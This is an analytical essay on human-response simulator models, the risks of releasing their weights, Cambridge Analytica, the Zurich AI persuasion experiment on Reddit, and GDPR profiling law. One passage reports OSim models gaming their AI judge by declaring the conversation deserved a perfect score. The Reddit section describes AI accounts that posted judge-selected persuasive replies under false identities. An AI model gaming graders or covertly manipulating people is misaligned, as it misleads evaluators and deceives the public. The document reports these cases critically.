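Be.FM comes from the University of Michigan and MobLab, a platform for economic games. To build it, Xie, Li and colleagues (*Be.FM*, 2025) trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on three sources: nine years of MobLab games with about 68,800 players, 883,350 answers to a personality test from 17,667 people, and summaries of 2,703 economics papers. In six of seven game roles, the trained models reproduced the spread of human choices better than Llama did without this training. They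 were still poor at predicting individuals. When the larger model predicted people's personality scores from their demographics, the correlation with the real scores was only 0.13.

In one test that came closer to manipulation, the researchers asked Be.FM how to change an experiment so that people would give more money to a stranger. It proposed reminders of social norms and cues of shared identity. Its suggestions for making people give less included reducing their accountability. Most of these ideas were already in the published literature, but the test showed that a user could ask the model for ways to influence people as well as for predictions.

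*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, is much broader. It combines 62 public datasets, including chatbot logs, Reddit threads, role-play and social-science experiments, into 21.4 million interactions, or about 10 billion tokens. The team first trained Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write the human side of these interactions. It then trained a separate expert model for each of 23 tasks and used the experts' best answers to train a single model, OSim-8B.

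OSim-8B averaged 64.6 on the 23 tasks, about level with GPT-5.5 (65.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5), which were among the strongest commercial models when the paper appeared. It also played the customer in simulated service chats, a setting it had not been trained on. Its reactions to the assistant scored 93.2 for similarity to people's reactions, compared with 93.5 for real people.

The comparison with commercial models probably overstates OSim's ability, because on many tasks the AI judge that graded the final test had also supplied the rewards in training. Zhou and colleagues caught their models exploiting that judge, for instance by announcing mid-conversation that the relationship deserved a perfect score, and had to add penalties to stop it. OSim-8B's result on BehaviorBench's personality questions was respectable for a model of its size but not a breakthrough. It correctly predicted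 people's answers from their demographics 29.4% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the best commercial model.

### Licences and warnings

| Release | How to get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Free download of the adapter | Users also need Llama 3.1, which carries Meta's licence and acceptable-use policy |
| Be.FM (2025) | Request form | Llama 3.1 licence and Be.FM's own terms of use |
| Be.FM 1.5 (2026) | Download | Apache 2.0 for the small version, Llama 3.3 licence and Meta's policy for the large one; Be.FM's own terms for both |
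| OSim (2026) | Free download | MIT licence |

Meta's policy forbids fraud and disinformation, among other uses. The Apache and MIT licences let people use, change and sell the software for nearly any purpose. Binz and colleagues require people to request access only for the Psych-101 test set, and their discussion of Centaur's future covers its use in science but not its misuse. In their closing discussion, Xie and colleagues also leave out misuse, though they recommend Be.FM to companies that want to "refine market strategies".

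The Be.FM team started cautiously. On the download page for the first 70-billion-parameter version of Be.FM, the team asked users to accept the terms and fill in a separate form. Its profile on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, described access as "limited to private sharing". For the large version of Be.FM 1.5, the team instead gives download instructions and treats use as agreement to the terms. The small version runs on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, which a hobbyist can buy.

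Zhou and colleagues are the most open about the danger, warning that people could use such models to impersonate others, produce tailored manipulative dialogue at scale, or optimise products for engagement at users' expense. They write that "research-oriented licensing" and guidance on discouraged uses reduce these risks. However, Featherless' *osim-8b* (2026) and Friendli's *osim-4b-post*, listings by two companies that run models for customers, both give the licence as MIT, which does not restrict use to research. CMU-LTI's *osim-8b-mid*, the university's page for an intermediate version, describes intended uses but lists no discouraged ones. A research-only licence would not stop a determined fraudster, but it could have given the university grounds to act against a company that ignored it.

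### What a developer can no longer do

If Carnegie Mellon learned that a gang was rehearsing phone scams on OSim, it could delete its download page but not existing copies. One outsider, liminalstoat, has already published *osim-4b-mlx-4bit*, a compressed version of the 4-billion-parameter model that runs on an iPhone. A phone that runs the model offline sends the developer no record of the questions or answers. A stricter licence on the next version would not stop the gang either, because it could keep using the old one.

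Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list the inability to withdraw access and to monitor use among the defining properties of open models. They note a partial exception when companies host open models for customers, since these companies know which models they are running and developers could work with them to detect abuse. Featherless or Friendli could close the gang's account, but the gang could still download the weights.

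Vetting people before they download a model is also unreliable. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. A request form like Be.FM's works only while every approved recipient keeps the files private. Releasing a model also limits participants' ability to withdraw their data. Stanford gives participants in its agent bank 25 years to withdraw, but once people have downloaded a trained model, nobody can remove a participant's influence from those copies.

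### What outsiders gain

In the dispute over Centaur's shortcuts, the critics could run altered experiments because the model was public, and Oh and Gobet could train their own versions because the data were public too. Because both models were open, Huang and colleagues could put Centaur and OSim through the same tests as commercial models. Nobody outside Simile can examine its agents this way without the company's cooperation.

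Open weights also let researchers check old results. Kapoor and colleagues note that commercial developers regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat a study that used them. Safety filters can also hinder research, since a realistic simulation of an online forum has to include some abuse. But many kinds of scrutiny require the training data as well as the weights, such as checking whether a simulator has memorised its test questions or finding out whose behaviour it learned.

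The political argument for open models is about who gets to predict people. If only platforms and well-funded companies have good simulators, a charity that wants to understand how a lender words its offers has no comparable tool. Open models narrow that gap but don't close it, because large companies still have far more behavioural data. Percy Liang, one of Simile's founders, had earlier co-written the paper in which Kapoor and colleagues argued for spreading such power more widely.

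### How much does a released model add?

In 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, studied how risk changes as developers give wider access to a model. It consulted AI developers and researchers through working groups, interviews and a survey, then mapped types of risk against a scale from restricted to fully open models. IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that the risk of malicious use rises with access, while the risk of reinforcing bias goes up and down. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the changes are. A model can be riskier open than closed and still add almost nothing to what a fraudster can already do.

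Kapoor and colleagues' test assesses an open model's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to what exists without it. An assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences without the open model, and looks for evidence of what the model adds. The assessor then considers how easily society could defend against the added risk and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of open-model misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

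Someone who wants to pick the most manipulative of 100 messages can already prompt a commercial chatbot, run a general open-weight model, or try the messages on a live audience. Existing defences are weak, since a chatbot will usually score messages on request.

Centaur adds little to this. It learned from laboratory choices, and general-purpose models predict individuals' survey answers better. Oh and Gobet, who also released their own models, argue that such abstract tasks limit the potential for misuse. The most worrying exception is gambling, because so much of Psych-101 consists of people choosing between slot machines. A casino might use Centaur to compare payout schedules, but its records of customers' bets should be a much better guide to what keeps them playing.

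In the Upworthy tests, a model trained on reactions to real messages, and small enough to run on a laptop, beat a prompted Opus 5.5. Releasing the small model would give a sender better predictions and remove the need for an account that a company could suspend. A released copy of Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model could make a cheap chatbot more persuasive. New defences would be hard to build because a message selected by a simulator looks like any other message, unlike a known abusive image, which Kapoor and colleagues give as an example of something platforms can recognise and remove.

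OSim falls somewhere between these cases. It could help a scammer rehearse a conversation, but a good match with customers in service chats doesn't show that a lie that works on OSim would fool a person.

Researchers could settle much of this by sending real people messages chosen by an open behavioural model, by a prompted commercial model and at random, then comparing the effects. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with Centaur, Be.FM or OSim. There is also little information about misuse, and the lack of known cases is weak reassurance because private copies leave no logs for anyone to check.

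### Whether withholding the weights helps

One argument against withholding a behavioural model is that others can train a substitute cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues cite a cloud price of $1.80 an hour for an A100 in early 2024. At that rate, Centaur's five days of training would cost about $216, and the compute used is far below the thresholds in EU law. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models in 3 to 49 hours each, or roughly $5 to $90. With a large enough adapter, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Capable base models are already public and nobody can recall them, so withholding an adapter may delay others by only a couple of days.

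Those prices don't include the cost of data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. If each conversation took nine minutes and participants earned £9 an hour, the data would cost about £76,000. A national campaign could afford that, but most lone fraudsters could not. A platform's records of how millions of users responded to randomised messages are even harder to replicate, because an outsider would need the platform's audience to repeat the experiments.

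Cheap substitutes also work best on experiments similar to those they were trained on. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best untrained one on familiar kinds of experiment, but only three did so on new kinds. Someone with a modest dataset about headlines may therefore get a model that predicts responses to headlines well but responses to loan offers poorly. Releasing a broadly trained model would spare that person the work of collecting new data for each purpose. A developer that withholds a model can still release it once better evidence is in, but it cannot undo a release.

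On balance, withholding Centaur would have deprived psychologists of a useful tool and protected almost nobody, especially with Psych-101 freely available. The same goes for a model trained on the Upworthy archive, which is public. The argument for withholding is strongest when a model has learned from private records of how people responded to real messages. The developer then has to withhold the records as well as the weights, because anyone with the records could rebuild the model for a few hundred dollars. It must also trust every employee and approved user with access to either.

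## Misuse by people with authorised access: Cambridge Analytica and the Zurich Reddit experiment

In 2014, Facebook trusted an academic with access to user data, and the records he collected ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Ten years later, a team whose project had gone through ethics review at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit without telling them. Neither case involved a break-in or a lone employee defying an employer. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed the contract for the data himself.

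### How Facebook data reached a political firm

Researchers at Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre had found that a model could predict people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they "liked". Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate, SCL Elections, wanted to sell such predictions to American political campaigns. In early 2014 they approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university who had worked with Facebook and already had an app on its platform.

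Kogan's app was so valuable because it already existed when Facebook changed its rules, Commissioner Noah Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), written for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had let apps collect data about their users' friends, who might never have heard of the app. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this, but it applied the limits to new apps at once and gave existing apps another year. The FTC treated its staff's account as undisputed because Cambridge Analytica never answered the charges.

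Facebook had a chance to look more closely. In May 2014 Kogan asked to keep his access for research after the year was up. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), told Parliament that Facebook refused because the request would have breached its terms of service, but left the app running. Four weeks later Kogan's new company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL. The work went as follows:

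1. A survey company recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars to answer a questionnaire and connect the app to their Facebook accounts.
2. The app collected the participants' likes, along with their friends' names, birthdates, locations and likes.
3. Kogan trained a model on the participants' answers and likes, so that it could predict personality from likes alone.
4. The model scored the friends, who had not answered any questions.
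5. GSR matched the scores to voter records and sent the results to SCL.

Half of the early participants refused to connect the app. The organisers then added a promise that it would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". The app still collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles.

According to the FTC, between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, which gave GSR data on another 50 to 65 million people, or more than 200 friends per user. At least 30 million of the profiles belonged to identifiable Americans. Worldwide, about 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook estimated that GSR obtained data from up to 87 million profiles. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid just over $500,000 for the data, or roughly two cents for each identifiable American.

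Facebook's interface released the records themselves, so the company could no longer see or limit how they were used. Stanford's plan for its agent bank would instead keep the interviews on a server and send out only answers. SCL started as a customer of Kogan, an approved user, but was moving towards developing a model itself. In spring 2015 it also bought the data Kogan had used to train his model, and the ICO found discussions about repeating the survey without him.

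### Deleting the data and the models

After press reports in December 2015, Facebook told Kogan and SCL to delete the data, and both certified that they had. The ICO later found that SCL's staff had searched the servers for the data in early 2016. They were still removing more of it from linked databases and backups around the time Nix signed a deletion certificate in April 2017, and some were unsure whether the deletion had worked.

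The ICO also found copies of the data in personal Gmail accounts. It found evidence that Kogan or GSR had shared the data with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto and with Eunoia Technologies, a company founded by Christopher Wylie, who later became the best-known whistleblower in the case.

Even if SCL had deleted all the Facebook records, it would have kept much of their value. It had merged GSR's data into a larger database of voter files and consumer records, then used machine learning to add predicted scores, such as how partisan each person was. Deleting the records would not have removed those scores.

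The FTC's order of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any work product derived even partly from it, including algorithms and equations. It also barred the company from ever using, selling or benefiting from any of this material. The company had to name everyone it had shared the information with, according to Hunton's *FTC issues final order in Cambridge Analytica case*. Kogan and Nix had already agreed to similar deletion terms in settlements the FTC announced in July 2019.

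The FTC has used this remedy several times since. In 2021 it made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete models derived from its facial surveillance of shoppers.

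Against a solvent company, such an order removes a strong incentive to break the rules, because a fine alone might be worth paying if the company could keep the model. The order has to cover the records as well, or the company could retrain the model.

Cambridge Analytica, however, had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, a year and a half before the order. A bankruptcy trustee has to raise money for creditors, and millions of scored voter profiles could be sold. The order also binds the company's successors, so a buyer could not lawfully use the models. But hardly anyone was left to carry out the deletion or be punished for failing to. According to Phillips, the FTC dropped duties it had planned to impose on the trustee because enforcing them would have required the bankruptcy court's permission. Bankruptcy rules also prevented the trustee from handing the company's abandoned records to the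 FTC.

The ICO was in a better position because it had obtained 42 laptops and other computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, some of it under search warrants. Before returning equipment to SCL's administrators, its staff made sure that any data and models requiring deletion were destroyed. For copies held by other people, it had to rely on certificates of deletion, much as Facebook had. The FTC acknowledged that individuals or companies still had some of the data or models built from it. A regulator can't send an order to someone it doesn't know about, and a copied model has no label showing whose data trained it.

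Facebook paid $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about control over their data, and £500,000 in Britain. SCL was fined £18,000 for ignoring an ICO enforcement notice. Nix was banned from serving as a UK company director for seven years.

### Did the targeting work?

Cambridge Analytica's marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably exaggerated. The ICO also found little special about the methods. SCL's analysts mostly downloaded free, widely used software for building predictive models, tried several types and kept whichever predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data they were trained on but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted what their bosses were telling the public.

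The investigators could not establish which of GSR's data, if any, the firm used in any particular part of a campaign. They suspected that some of it played a role in the 2016 presidential election. They found no involvement in the Brexit campaign beyond early enquiries and a little work on the UK Independence Party's membership data.

Some newspapers and politicians treated the letter as an acquittal. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objects that it was a limited reply to a committee's questions, not an official report, and that pro-Brexit figures had spun it to suggest there was no wrongdoing at all. In the UK Parliament, the MP Kevin Brennan questioned the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, about evidence that the former Cambridge Analytica executive Brittany Kaiser had published after the letter.

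A full record of what Cambridge Analytica did would not settle whether personality targeting changes votes. The best-known evidence in its favour comes from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that Facebook advertisements matched to personality produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Critics replied that Facebook's delivery software, rather than chance, had determined who saw which version. In the British chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and Tappin, which assigned people at random, personalisation added less than half a percentage point.

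Kogan's scores therefore probably didn't move many votes. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone with similar records could copy a firm that relied on free software, and better models are now available. The app's users had also lost control of their data, whether or not the advertisements worked.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta". On 26 April 2025 the forum's volunteer moderators told members that a team from Zurich had been posting AI-written replies for months. The team posted 1,783 comments in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

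The researchers, who have kept their names private, described the experiment in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, their software replied to 1,061 posts, which it assigned at random to three conditions. In the generic condition, LLMs received only the post. In the personalised condition, another LLM first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. For the third condition, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas, and this model wrote replies in the forum's style.

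For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies. An LLM judge compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the system posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. This was message search on people who did not know they were in an experiment. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
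|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

According to the draft, the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as people's, and the personalised ones did better than 99% of regular commenters. The comparison with regular commenters matters because the 3% baseline for people includes all their careless replies, whereas the software posted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also checked that the advantage did not come from replying quickly.

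The figures have other problems. The team dropped every post that was later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. If people who felt pestered were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the AI replies would still have earned deltas on about 7% of all posts if every deleted one counted as a failure, assuming three equal groups. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not control for bots and trolls on the forum or for how its reward system works. A delta also shows only that someone acknowledged a good point that day, and people join the forum to hear good points.

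The experiment also cannot show why the replies worked. Every condition used the tournament, so we cannot tell how much the selection added. Some of the accounts also used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. A survivor's supposed experience, rather than an argument, may have persuaded some readers.

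Replies that used inferred personal attributes succeeded about one percentage point more often, a difference well within the margin of error. Replies from a model trained on winning comments succeeded much less often, but that condition used only one model, while the others used three. Learning to write like successful commenters is also a different task from learning to predict which of two replies will succeed.

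#### Could the researchers have done it openly?

The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a point about realism, since most earlier evidence came from paid volunteers who knew they were in a study.

But the team could have asked the moderators without alerting every member. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), compares the forum to a school, where a researcher asks the administration before starting. She also thinks the study probably couldn't be called low-risk, because it involved posing as a trauma therapist. The moderators had worked with researchers before and told Retraction Watch they were happy to provide data. They pointed out that OpenAI had used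 a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test its models' persuasiveness without experimenting on members. That method can't fully replace a live experiment, because it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. The moderators might well have refused a live experiment, but that is a poor reason not to ask them.

### Why the ethics committee could only advise

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told nobody on the forum about the experiment until they had finished collecting data. They also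 broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and Reddit's ban on deceptive impersonation. Their draft nevertheless states that the committee approved the study.

The committee had no power to stop the Reddit experiment. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires permission from a cantonal ethics commission for research on diseases or on how the body works, including studies that take saliva samples for that purpose. Experiments on the opinions of healthy people usually fall outside the Act. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) offers an internal review of such experiments to researchers who want one, perhaps because a funder or journal requires it. The policy recognises that deceiving people, or studying them without their knowledge, can harm them, but leaves it to the project's manager to arrange a review. The researchers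 therefore did not need official permission to argue with a thousand strangers under false identities.

The project also changed after the review. According to Pursuit, the committee had considered arguments based on values, and the researchers never sought approval for replies tailored to guesses about a user's race, age or politics. The lead researcher had left the university by the time the experiment began. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that none of its researchers or students were working on the project by then, and that responsibility therefore lay with the team. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning it gave the principal investigator, unless the principal investigator and the lead researcher were different people. Either way, the team still benefited from the university's review after its leader was no longer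 subject to university discipline.

Ethics committees have some indirect power because many journals and funders won't publish or fund research on people without an ethics review. That may influence academics who want to publish, but it has no effect on a lobbying firm, which can run the same software and keep the results to itself.

### The response and what has changed

Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. The university at first defended the study's value. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that it had no authority to block publication. After several days of criticism, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users, but she first had to work out whether the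 university or the individual researchers were responsible for it.

The faculty promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before experiments. Its current self-assessment form, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question on whether a study might conflict with the norms of the platform its participants use. According to the notes, researchers will often need to work with community representatives. They may still depart from the community's rules if they weigh and justify the consequences. A researcher who ticks "yes" is only "recommended" to apply to the committee.

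*Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), the University of Zurich faculty's advice to applicants, tells them to return to the committee if changes to the project alter their answers in a way that raises new concerns. This would cover a switch to personalised messages, provided the researcher reports it. A registration can last up to four years.

None of this gives the committee a veto. University of Zurich's *Research involving Human Beings*, its current guidance page, confirms that the law still requires no ethics review for studies outside the Human Research Act. But a university can set stricter rules than the law does. University of Basel's *University Ethics Committee* announces that certain kinds of project, including those involving minors, must now undergo review.

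Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit has since begun asking some accounts to prove that a person is behind them, but only those it already suspects. This probably would not have caught the Zurich accounts. They earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, and the researchers reported that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written their comments.

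### Who could have stopped them

| | Cambridge Analytica | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | Kogan, through an app on Facebook's platform; then SCL, by contract | The researchers, through Reddit accounts and widely available LLMs |
| Rules in place | Facebook's terms; the promise made to app users | Reddit's and the forum's rules; the committee's advice |
| Who could have acted in time | Facebook | Reddit and the moderators, had they known; the university, while it employed the lead researcher |
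| How it came to light | Journalists in 2015; a former insider in 2018 | The researchers told the moderators afterwards |

Facebook could have cut off Kogan's access, and his request to extend it was a warning sign, but the company let the app run. In the Reddit experiment, the ethics committee knew about the plan but couldn't forbid it, and the moderators, who would have acted, weren't aware of it. More rules would have made little difference in either case. It would have helped more if Facebook had disconnected the app when it turned down Kogan's request, or if the committee could have withheld permission until the moderators agreed.

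Both cases also became public through people who had taken part. Wylie helped build Cambridge Analytica's operation before he went to the press in 2018, and protected channels for whistleblowers might have brought someone forward sooner. The Zurich team had always planned to disclose its experiment, as researchers who deceive their subjects are supposed to do. A political consultant using the same 16 drafts and judge would have had no reason to write to the moderators.

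## GDPR rules on profiling, from interview to targeted message

Data-protection law applies even to an organisation that, like Cambridge Analytica, already has the data and so can't be stopped by a platform cutting off its access. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The developer of a simulator is usually a controller, and its board can't exempt it from these duties. Every member state has a data-protection authority, which can inspect a company and order it to stop using data. For the most serious breaches, the authority can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

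Suppose a political party in an EU country interviews 1,000 volunteers, builds an agent bank from the transcripts, and tests 100 messages on the agents. It then buys consumer records on a million people, infers traits such as political views and anxiety, and sends each group of voters the message that scored best with similar agents.

| Step | Whose data the party uses | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
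| Interview the volunteers | The volunteers' | Legal basis, limits on later uses, explicit consent for sensitive subjects, impact assessment |
| Build the simulator | The volunteers' | The same, plus telling them which contractors receive their data |
| Test the messages | The volunteers', or nobody's if the model is anonymous | Keeping to the purpose the volunteers agreed to |
| Sort and contact the voters | The voters' | Legal basis, sensitive-data rules, notice, right to object, limits on automated decisions |

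The voters gain rights only in the last step, after the party has chosen its messages.

### Interviewing the volunteers

The party needs a legal basis under Article 6 before it uses anyone's data. For interviews, the natural basis is consent. The party can instead rely on its "legitimate interest", but only if it needs the data for that interest and the volunteer's own interests and rights don't outweigh the party's interest.

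A long interview will also collect data that Article 9 protects, such as details of a person's health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions. Organisations may not use such data unless an exception applies. A political party may use data about its members and regular contacts if it keeps the data in-house, but it will normally need explicit consent from other volunteers.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, the party must state its purposes when it collects the data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Volunteers who agreed to help the party understand voters' concerns have not clearly agreed to help it find the most frightening message about crime. The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. According to its preamble, statistical results must not be used to support decisions about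 particular people. The party therefore could not use this exception to sort individual voters, but it could argue that finding the message that works best on average is a statistical purpose.

Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as large-scale use of sensitive data usually does. The duty arises from risks to any "natural person", which could include voters who later receive the messages. However, the list of required contents mentions only risks to data subjects, the people whose data the party uses. A party could therefore write an honest assessment of the risk that transcripts leak without discussing manipulation. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, and it has to consult the authority only if it can't reduce a high risk.

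### Building the simulator

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, including preferences and behaviour. Using an agent to predict one volunteer's answers fits this definition even if nobody acts on the prediction.

If the party hires a contractor to build the agents, it might remove the volunteers' names first. The leading case on the effect of doing so is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should get compensation. It replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key. Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not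 mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled his decision.

The CJEU overturned the lower court's judgment and held that a person's opinion is personal data about that person. However, coded data are not personal data for everyone who holds them, and a recipient with no realistic way of identifying the people may fall outside the law. The organisation that collected the data must still tell people who the recipients will be, even if those recipients cannot identify anyone.

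So the party has to tell the volunteers about its contractor. The contractor could argue that it holds no personal data, but this would be hard to defend for two-hour life stories, since someone's town, job and family history are often enough to identify them. The argument would be easier to defend for answers to a short multiple-choice questionnaire.

#### Does a trained model contain personal data?

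The party might train a model on the interviews instead of putting each transcript into a prompt. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed models trained on personal data in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers such a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting data about the people in the training set and the chance of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant, given every method someone is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document the evidence for this.

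A model designed to provide information about particular people in its training data can't count as anonymous. The Board's example is a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate their voice. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that imitates a particular volunteer. A model that predicts only how the public will respond is much more likely to count as anonymous, and the question doesn't arise for a model trained only on click counts such as Upworthy's.

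Suppose the party lied to the volunteers about its purpose, which made the training unlawful. If the model still contains their data, the authority has to judge case by case whether the party may keep using it. Another organisation that wants to use the model should first check how the party developed it. If the model is truly anonymous, the Board thinks the earlier breach should not affect whether running it is lawful.

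The authority can still penalise the training itself, and the Opinion lists deleting the dataset or the model as possible measures, where proportionate in the case. The American order against Cambridge Analytica was broader because it applied whether or not anyone could recover personal data from the model.

### Testing the messages

The party now uses every agent to predict a reaction to each of the 100 messages. This uses the volunteers' data, so it must fall within what they agreed to. A volunteer who withdraws her consent can have her transcript deleted. The voters have no GDPR rights at this stage because the party has not yet used any data about them. If the party ran the search on an anonymous model, the GDPR would not apply to it.

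The GDPR protects a person when someone uses data about her. Its main gap for human-response simulators is that a population-level simulator with no data about her can still find a message that will manipulate her.

### Sorting a million voters

The law becomes much stricter when the party infers voters' politics from their shopping. Since a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU has treated information as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, as a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the information doesn't have to be correct. The party therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its model is often wrong.

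From 2017, Austria's postal company did almost exactly this kind of sorting, using social and demographic data to estimate Austrians' party preferences. It sold target-group addresses to organisations for advertising. One man objected to the company's guess about his politics and sued for €1,000. In 2023 the CJEU held that a GDPR breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must show actual damage, although it need not be serious, and few voters will sue over a guess they never saw.

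The party could ask a million strangers for explicit consent, but most would probably ignore the request. National law can sometimes remove the need for consent. In 2018, Spain's parliament gave parties a broad power to collect people's political opinions, but the Constitutional Court struck down the provision the following year because it lacked adequate safeguards.

Impulsiveness, loneliness and a tendency to trust authority are useful to a manipulator, but Article 9 doesn't cover them unless they reveal something protected, such as a mental illness. The party may try to justify sorting voters by these traits as a legitimate interest, but it must then weigh that interest against the voters' rights.

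The party must also tell voters where it got their data, within a month or when it first contacts them, whichever is earlier. Under Article 21, voters can object to profiling based on legitimate interest, and the party must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the party must stop whatever its grounds. The British regulator treats political messages as direct marketing, although the GDPR does not define the term. An objection can keep a voter off the party's list, but the party still has what it already learned about persuading people like her.

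### When a prediction counts as a decision

Article 22 prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Two cases about credit scores settle much of what the article covers.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but refused to reveal how it weighted the factors, calling this a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

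The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency would not have had to explain the score because the lender made the decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

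In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. She asked how the assessment worked. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead required an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand and challenge the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see.

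After these rulings, a company that sells predictions about individuals can't avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to its customer, or cite secrecy as a reason to explain nothing. But both women in these cases had lost something they wanted, whereas a voter who gets one message instead of another can still vote as she likes, and she will rarely know that the party chose which message to send her.

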